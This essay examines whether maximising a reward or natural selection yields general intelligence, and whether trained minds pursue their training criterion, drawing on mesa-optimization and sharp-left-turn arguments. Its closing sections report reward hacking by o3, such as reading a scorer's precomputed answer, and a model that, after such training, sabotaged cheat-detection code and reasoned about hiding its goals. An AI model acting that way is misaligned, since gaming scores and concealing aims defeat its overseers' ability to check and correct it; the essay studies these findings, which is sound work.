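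Silver and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't have to wait for the final reward. It can learn that some situations usually lead to reward, and then treat reaching them as progress. It can also learn to predict how the world works and use the predictions to plan. Both methods make learning much faster, but an agent can't tell that a situation is promising until it has seen where similar situations lead.

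The main evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward during the game. It discovered new opening sequences and learned when to play safe, and the same method also worked for chess and shogi. However, AlphaZero played against itself, so nearly every game of Go had a winner and gave it something to learn from. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles may fumble with quarrying equipment for years without getting any reward.

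AlphaZero also shows that a very demanding objective can fail to produce general intelligence, since learning Go gave the program no ability at anything else. To produce general intelligence, an objective has to require many different kinds of ability, and whether it does depends more on the world than on the reward.

### One number or many

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that a single number cannot capture everything an intelligent agent has to balance. A weighted combination of goals, which Silver and colleagues had suggested one number could represent, misses some good compromises.

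Suppose a squirrel can forage in the open, which gives it 10 units of food and no safety, or stay in its nest, which gives it 10 units of safety and no food. It can also forage close to trees and get 4 units of each. If we score each option by a weighted sum of food and safety, with weights that add up to 1, foraging close to trees always scores 4, while the better of the other two options scores at least 5. A squirrel that maximised any such sum would starve or get eaten.

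This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single number can combine goals in other ways. Multiplying food by safety gives the compromise a score of 16 and both extremes a score of zero. Natural selection combines needs roughly this way, since a well-fed squirrel that dies before breeding leaves no offspring.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that some preferences don't fit any such formula. Someone who would not accept the slightest extra danger for any amount of food ranks options by danger first and compares food only when the danger is equal. If danger and food can both vary continuously, no way of giving each option a single number reproduces that ranking. But an animal with that preference would never leave its nest, so this exception matters little for evolution.

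A better reason for separate rewards is that priorities change. An agent that tracks food and water separately can learn about both and switch as soon as water becomes more important, while an agent that has observed only their total has little information to guide it when their relative importance changes. Animals keep such needs separate. According to Vamplew and colleagues, thirst raises the value that the brain assigns to drinking, and pain prompts an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

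However, Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises for a single objective, reproductive fitness, and that it gave animals these separate drives. This largely answers the objection for evolution, because selection by one criterion produced minds that balance several goals. Artificial agents might similarly develop their own internal rewards. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an agent would have to change its own structure to do so, and that designers would do better to build in the separate goals.

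That is sensible engineering advice, partly for safety. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. An agent with separate goals could at least show its overseers which goals it had sacrificed for others. But the danger isn't evidence that the pebble reward would fail to produce general intelligence, since the paperclip machine is dangerous only because it is so capable.

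### Tuning and inventing

Glukhov, who denies that reproduction is evolution's objective, adds that most genetic variation makes no difference to fitness and that evolution does not necessarily lead to more complex organisms. These points count against the idea that selection for reproduction reliably produces intelligence, though intelligence could still have helped some of our ancestors reproduce.

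Glukhov's more original argument is that maximising a reward can tune a design but cannot invent one. Sense organs reduce errors by sending overlapping signals through many cells. Each extra cell makes errors rarer but uses resources, so there is a best number of cells, and selection can approach it by adding one at a time. Engineers use a better method called a block code, which adds a short summary to each block of data that helps the receiver repair errors. Protecting four bits against any single error by repetition takes 12 bits, because each bit must be sent three times. A code invented by the mathematician Richard Hamming takes only seven. Glukhov argues that adjusting the number of repetitions would never lead to such a code.

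He is probably right about that, but selection for reproduction did lead to Hamming. An objective can lead to an invention by producing an inventor, though selection must still be able to reach the inventor's abilities in small, useful steps.

Glukhov also doubts that human behaviour maximises reward. A typical criminal could earn more over a lifetime in an honest job, and a typical innovator gains little or nothing from innovating. One could answer that criminals want excitement and innovators want to follow a calling, but if one can always choose the reward to fit the behaviour, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis.

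### Testing the hypothesis

In the TechTalks essay *Building artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Herbert Roitblat argues that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compares this to the Molière character who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Such an explanation fits any ability after the fact but does not help predict which abilities will appear.

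The criticism is partly right. Silver and colleagues write that if an environment needs social intelligence, maximising reward will produce it, and it is hard to see how that could be false. But researchers could test their claim that very different rewards demand similar abilities. They could put copies of one learner in the same rich world, reward some for collecting pebbles and others for collecting acorns, and list in advance the abilities that each reward should produce. They could then give every agent new tasks unrelated to collecting. The hypothesis would gain support if both groups learned these tasks well, and lose some if each was good only at collecting.

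Roitblat's other objection is that rewards select among alternatives but do not create them. For example, a mouse put in a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, a way of representing the board, and a method for searching possible moves, so it never had to discover that players take turns or which actions are allowed.

One reader replies that nobody thinks learning starts from nothing, and that survival and reproduction shaped the structures animals inherit. This is a good answer for evolution, because mutation produces variants and selection keeps the useful ones for later generations to build on. It is weaker for AI, because people have supplied many of the starting structures.

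### Prediction came first

In 2021 Silver and colleagues considered whether something other than reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. They argued that prediction alone cannot produce goal-directed intelligence, because it gives an agent no principle for choosing actions. They also thought that learning from human data would mostly limit a system to what people already do, just as a system would be unlikely to learn how to build a nut harvester from a large set of data on squirrels collecting nuts.

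Yet developers first train today's broadest AI systems to predict human text, then add reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the result of long work on pre-training (the prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment.

Earlier attempts to train agents by reward from the start had gone badly. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes working at OpenAI on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agents pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so they hardly ever got a reward to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which already represents what is on the screen in useful ways. Karpathy calls the language model's pre-training "crappy evolution" because it provides a starting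 point, as evolution does for animals, and nobody knows how to evolve that starting point in a computer.

The claim that prediction is not enough by itself has held up fairly well, since developers did find it worthwhile to add rewards. But prediction has produced more capability than the argument suggested. Much human text records what people did to achieve their goals, so a model that predicts it well can often produce a workable plan. The conjecture about learning has held up less well, because no system trained on reward alone has become nearly as broadly capable as those trained first on text.

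These systems can now solve some problems that are new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but when the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent overall. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many actions a model needs. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores 1 per cent on that level.

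According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with the Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. Astra devised its own compact notation for the rules of unfamiliar games, which counts against Roitblat's view that only human designers can supply a machine's representations. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

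Language models therefore show that an objective very different from reproduction can lead to broad ability. But they do not independently confirm that evolution can produce general intelligence, because the human text they learn from already contains products of evolution and culture, including many solutions to problems people found worth solving.

These models are probably broad because the text they predict is varied, rather than because predicting it is difficult. Text covers cookery, law, quarrels and mathematics, so predicting it requires some grasp of all of them. Predicting the weather is also very hard, but a model that does it well is good only at forecasting weather. An objective can be arbitrarily difficult and still produce a narrow system if the difficulty is all of one kind, as with Go.

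### When every failure can kill

In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy argued that animals face more pressure to be general than language models do, because an animal that fails at any task may die. He used this to explain why language models were "spiky", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others. A model could write good code but miscount the letters in "strawberry", because that mistake was not fatal.

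A calculation makes his point more exact. Suppose an animal must survive ten dangers to breed. A generalist has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one. A specialist always survives nine of them but has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the tenth. The specialist's average chance of survival per danger is slightly higher, at 91 per cent against 90. But the generalist survives all ten dangers 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the specialist only 10 per cent. Selection would therefore strongly favour the generalist, even though training on the average score would slightly favour the specialist.

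Selection acts strongly against failure when the task is common and deadly, but hardly at all when the task is rare or the failure is harmless. This answers the obvious objection that animals fail at many tasks. Moths circle lamps, which they have never had to learn about, and Glukhov notes that birds can see ultraviolet light and people cannot, although it could be useful to us. In the calculation, if the tenth danger arises in only one life in 100, the specialist survives to breed 99 per cent of the time and the generalist 39 per cent.

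So Karpathy's argument explains why animals can handle the range of dangers their ancestors regularly met, but not why any animal can do mathematics, which lies well outside that range. Animals can also handle a wide range of dangers with a set of special-purpose skills, as indigo buntings and honeybees seem to do.

Patel describes a related suggestion by Shulman and the writer Gwern Branwen that birds have the same kind of scalable learning ability as primates, but a bird with a much larger brain could not stay in the air. Our ancestors could benefit from each increase in intelligence because they had hands for making tools. If so, birds and our ancestors faced much the same danger of death, but a little more intelligence was more useful to our ancestors.

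Current models are uneven. The Decoder reports that in a test from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a harness that people had written for it, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The later Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record, but it improved much less on a private set of puzzles described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. The creator of the private set thinks this fits training on similar kinds of puzzles, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

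Some of the unevenness comes from the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but got low scores on the benchmark's simple-looking games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. A person who forgot why they had made each move would also do badly.

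A model can lead a general ranking and still have similar gaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine tests, with 59 points, but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and several other models at office work. Its score on a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers was the highest, but only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the overall lead with 65.

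This unevenness is consistent with Karpathy's explanation but gives it little support, because animals' abilities are uneven too and nobody has tested animals and models on the same broad range of tasks. The gaps also change quickly. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about six months, without anyone making failure fatal. Developers can give more weight to the tasks a model does badly, although this may add a particular skill without making the model more general.

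### Learning from experience

Silver and colleagues prefer agents that learn from the consequences of their own actions because such agents can find and correct errors in their knowledge and discover behaviour that nobody has recorded. Patel quotes Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, as saying that someone who built an AI as capable as a squirrel would be "most of the way" to general intelligence. On this view, the difficult part is an algorithm that learns from experience, which squirrels already have.

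Karpathy disagrees about the animals. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned to run by trial and error, so brain maturation may explain much of what looks like learning. He thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for movements, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. Patel replies that, because of the genomic bottleneck, genes can pass on a few skills like the zebra's but not most of what an adult knows.

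Silver and Sutton returned to the argument in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that human data produced broadly capable models, but expect it to improve them little in fields such as mathematics and science, where the most useful discoveries are not yet in any text. They want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their actions in the world. A fitness agent, for example, might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjust the combination according to whether the user is satisfied. This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues, because people can keep changing what goes into the reward even though it is still one number.

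One example is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each step. This is good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond its human examples when a computer can check the results. It is weaker evidence for fields such as politics or medicine, where results may take years to appear and people may disagree about whether they are good.

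Experience can also improve the learning method itself. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, including Silver, used a computer to search for a learning rule. Many agents used the current version of the rule to learn in a range of environments, and an outer loop adjusted the rule to increase the reward they collected. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games and several leading ones on tests not used in the search.

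This resembles evolution more than training a single agent does, because the outer loop produced a learning method that the agents then used. It also goes well beyond the short formula that Byrnes discussed. But people chose the agents' networks, the environments and the general form of the rule, and the outer loop calculated how to change the rule instead of relying on random mutations. The agents learned to play games but did not become general problem solvers.

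A closer test of the evolutionary path would start with agents that had seen no human text, reward them for something as simple as collecting pebbles, and let them learn in a world with many kinds of problems, including those posed by other agents. If they developed language and could then learn tasks unrelated to pebbles, it would be hard to attribute the result to human culture.

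## Do evolved minds pursue the criterion that selected them?

An agent that learns to run a quarry because it is rewarded for pebbles might end up wanting the counter on the quarry gate to go up instead of wanting pebbles, if a rising counter always came with reward during training. Similarly, intelligence spread among our ancestors because it helped them leave descendants, yet hardly anyone uses it to leave as many as possible.

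### Drives instead of a goal

Natural selection acts on a motive only through the behaviour the motive causes. Ancestors who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit and honey, which are rich in energy, and those who spat out bitter things swallowed fewer poisons. Newborns reject bitter tastes without being taught and without needing to know how taste affects reproduction. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, a response becomes an instinct if it is consistently helpful over many generations.

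Other drives probably evolved in much the same way. People who wanted sex tended to have children, and people who loved their children tended to keep them alive. Status brought allies and mates, and people curious enough to explore knew where else to look for food in a bad year. Each drive only had to increase the number of descendants on average, in the conditions our ancestors lived in.

General intelligence then serves the drives. The hungry child in Chiappe and MacDonald's example aims to stop being hungry, not to reproduce, whatever plan the child comes up with.

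Selection could hardly have produced people who wanted only to maximize their fitness. Nobody had the concept of fitness until recently, so nobody could have wanted to maximize it. Feedback would also have come too late, because a meal's effect on someone's number of grandchildren takes decades to appear, whereas honey tastes sweet at once. *the evolution argument sucks* (2026), an essay criticizing the use of evolution as evidence about AI, adds that genes could not reliably specify such an abstract goal for every environment a child might grow up in.

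### What contraception changed

Contraception separates sex from reproduction. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 85 in 100 women who have regular sex without contraception become pregnant within a year, compared with about 7 in 100 who use the pill in the typical, imperfect way. Contraception can therefore reduce the effect of sexual desire on the number of offspring by more than 90 per cent without changing the desire itself.

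The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put world fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries it was below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable without migration. Contraception is one cause of the decline, because it lets people limit how many children they have without giving up sex. Schooling, work and the expense of raising children also contribute, because they affect how many children people want.

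Selection has had almost no time to respond to the pill, which went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago. Even if a genetic variant led its carriers to have 20 per cent more children than other people, an enormous advantage, it would need about 38 generations, or 950 years, to spread from one person in 1,000 to half the population. Low birth rates therefore show what people do when their circumstances change faster than their genes, and these rates may not last.

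### The inference for AI

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how the same gap could arise in AI. Training favours models that score well, so if a model plans towards a goal, that goal may differ from the training objective as long as pursuing it also scored well during training. For example, if every exit in the training mazes is green, an agent that looks for exits and an agent that looks for green things get the same score. They behave differently only in a maze where the exit is another colour.

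Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a more alarming conclusion. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that people stayed roughly in line with reproductive fitness for most of their history, then acquired a lot of technology, including contraception, in one fast burst. Soares calls the corresponding moment in AI the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to work in many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training does not.

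Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the argument with food. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), selection favoured people who enjoyed sugar, and people with more control over their surroundings then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Developers likewise can't directly give a model a desire to help people, and can only reward signs of helpfulness, such as users' approval. A model with more power than it had in training might drug people to make them express happiness, or might pursue something that resembles human wellbeing as little as sucralose resembles food.

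In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to many readers' objection that most people want children. They reply that people compete much harder for prestigious jobs than to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and prevents every disease. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents love their children but are indifferent to their genes.

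The sperm bank is the better example. *the evolution argument sucks* points out that selection favours inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them, and that an animal gains nothing by making spare copies of its DNA. If the treated children passed on their family's traits in some other way, their parents would still have met selection's criterion. But children conceived with donated sperm inherit the donor's traits through DNA as usual, and most men who could have many more children this way don't try.

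### Was fitness ever the target?

The writer Kaj Sotala thinks the argument starts from a false premise, because fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the target of selection. He imagines breeding moths for pale wings. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene for paleness, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third reproduce. The gene's share then rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent, which means it had 1.38 times the fitness of the alternative gene. The breeder's target was pale wings, and the fitness figure only describes how strongly the breeder selected for them.

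In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. For example, bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote spread by killing their neighbours. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin only wastes energy, and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin useful again. Sotala concludes that we should compare what people do with the particular things their ancestors were selected to do, such as caring for children, and that people mostly still do those things.

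He also doubts that contraception was such a break with the past, since people limited their families long before it, sometimes by infanticide. Anthropologists recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers, who can put them to work. Small modern families may therefore come from an old tendency to weigh children against other things. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any. He argues that if selection for many competing motives left us this attached to children, an AI system trained consistently towards one aim might keep to it even better.

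One critic replies that the changes in favoured traits are not arbitrary. A breeder could choose a wing colour at random, but dark moths spread in sooty English cities because birds overlooked them. Survival and reproduction explain which colour spreads each time, so it makes sense to call them the criterion. Similarly, when a Go program is trained, the tactics that win change as its opponents improve, but winning remains the criterion.

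The critic's other point, that an old drive can lead to new behaviour once its owner has new options, matters more for AI. People have always feared disease, but for most of history they could do little except pray or endure it. Then, with much the same fears, they wiped out smallpox. Similarly, an AI system could keep every drive it had in training and still behave in ways nobody saw during training.

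Sotala accepts this weaker version of the argument, that a drive may stop producing the results it was selected for. He rejects the claim that the human case shows behaviour changing beyond recognition. An ancient Babylonian, he argues, would probably have understood why anyone would want to destroy a disease, even if the method made no sense to him. This is a fair reply about human values, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a system with recognizable motives may still harm people.

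### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that people are a huge success by evolution's standard. If evolution has a score, he argues, it is something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and there are over eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He thinks it hardly matters that individuals use condoms. If intelligence usually turned a species away from reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out this way, but we have found none.

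Commenters object that selection favours whatever becomes more common *relative to its rivals*, even if total numbers fall. In the earlier example of animals sharing food, a larger brain spread even though the same food then supported fewer animals. Selection therefore does not favour large populations as such, and a large human population is weak evidence about whether people are trying to spread their genes.

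This objection is correct about selection, but Cannell still has a point about drives. For thousands of years people used their intelligence to farm, store food and treat the sick because they wanted to eat and keep their children alive. Those drives kept producing more descendants even as people became able to do far more. They began to do so less reliably only when contraception let people have sex without pregnancy.

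The missing ruins are weaker evidence, because only one technological species is known to have evolved on Earth, so this kind of failure has had no other opportunities to occur. Cannell also expects selection to correct the problem, since some people consciously try to have many descendants, and any genes that contribute to this would spread if everyone else stopped reproducing. That could well happen, but it would take centuries. In AI, the equivalent correction would have to come before the system did serious harm.

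### One training run or two

Pope thinks the whole comparison is mistaken. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that evolution shaped the learning process (the outer loop) and each person's brain then learns afresh, so people today are not minds that trained on the savanna and then moved to the city. A child who grows up with ice cream eats it, finds it rewarding and learns to want more, just as a child on the savanna learned to want honey. These are separate training runs with different experiences, so their different tastes are unsurprising. A deployed AI model, by contrast, is the same model that its developers trained.

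Evolution also could not correct people's behaviour as it happened, for example by withholding the reward a child gets from eating ice cream. Developers can watch what a model does during training and stop rewarding behaviour they don't want. Pope writes that to repeat the human case, developers would have to create an inner learner whose rewards are defined without reference to human aims, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer loop, and leave it unsupervised. He considers this absurd engineering even for someone who cares only about capability.

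*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far when he says evolution should not count as evidence for anything about the pace of AI. By that standard, we would have to discard almost every historical comparison once we understood its mechanism. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes his claim that what an animal learns is lost when it dies, since crows, for example, pass on patterns of tool use. But this objection is mostly about why human abilities grew so fast, and it does not affect his argument about motives.

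Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the two processes differ, but think the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also part of the supplement, they argue that our small genome limited selection to simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve this. A model can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound friendly in each situation without caring about anyone.

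Models can plausibly do this, but that doesn't mean they usually will. Training also somewhat favors simple solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, and one general disposition to help may be simpler than millions of separate imitations. We can't tell from human evolution which of these training produces, because evolution never adjusted a brain directly.

The sources therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. *the evolution argument sucks* accepts that a process which selects by one criterion can produce a mind with other goals, and Sotala accepts nearly the same claim. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how far those goals will diverge by default, and about whether developers will notice in time. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection, which seems right as long as someone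 is monitoring the behaviour being selected. But a breeder can only select against behaviour he sees, and a developer who mistakes unwanted behaviour for the intended kind will keep rewarding it.

### When the score and the task come apart

Experiments on AI models provide more direct evidence. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described how OpenAI's o3 behaved on automatically scored programming and research tasks. The model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) on one set of tasks, where it could usually see how the scoring worked, and in 8 of 1,087 (0.7 per cent) on a larger and more varied set. In one case, instead of writing a fast program as required, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that.

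When METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time. So the model could apparently represent the intended task accurately and still pursue the score.

This supports the worry that training a model on a score doesn't reliably make it pursue what the score was meant to measure. But it is almost the reverse of contraception. People who use contraception follow their drives instead of the criterion that selected them, while o3 pursued something very like its training criterion instead of what its designers intended. A closer parallel would be a model that accepted a lower score to pursue some other learned goal.

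An experiment at Anthropic tested what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that the tests appear to pass, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real goals in about half of its answers.

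MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the same training with an added instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The models generalized very differently even though the rewards, and most of the behaviour they produced, were the same in both versions.

This is good evidence for Hubinger and colleagues' point, since the criterion alone didn't determine what the model became. It also gives Pope some support, because the researchers could see the problem and greatly reduce it by changing a few words, which evolution could never have done. But they had the unusual advantage of knowing what to look for, since they had supplied the tricks and chosen tasks on which the tricks worked. Neither experiment shows how well developers would handle a flaw they hadn't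 thought of, or how a much more capable model would behave.

### Why more ability widens the gap

A drive is most likely to agree with the criterion that selected it when there are few options. An ape choosing among leaves, figs and honey will pick honey whether it goes by sweetness or by energy. A chemist can choose among millions of compounds, including sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and provides no energy. The chemist's taste in food may be no different from the ape's, but the more options an intelligent being can find or invent, the more likely it is that the option that best satisfies a drive will do poorly by the criterion.

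People can therefore use their intelligence for things that don't help them reproduce. This is consistent with the idea that selection for reproduction produced general intelligence, because the ability had to help people reproduce only while it was spreading. Curiosity about plants and animals probably helped our ancestors find food, and the same curiosity can lead someone with enough food and a telescope to study astronomy.

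Selection still acts on people who do astronomy. If people with some inherited trait keep having fewer children than everyone else, the trait will become rarer, however useful it is for understanding the stars. Selection could raise birth rates without reducing intelligence, by strengthening the desire for children.

AI developers can also keep selecting, by retraining a model or withdrawing it. But a model's high score shows only what it can do and how it behaved during the test. If it later gains options that the test didn't include, it may use the same ability to pursue aims that the score didn't measure.
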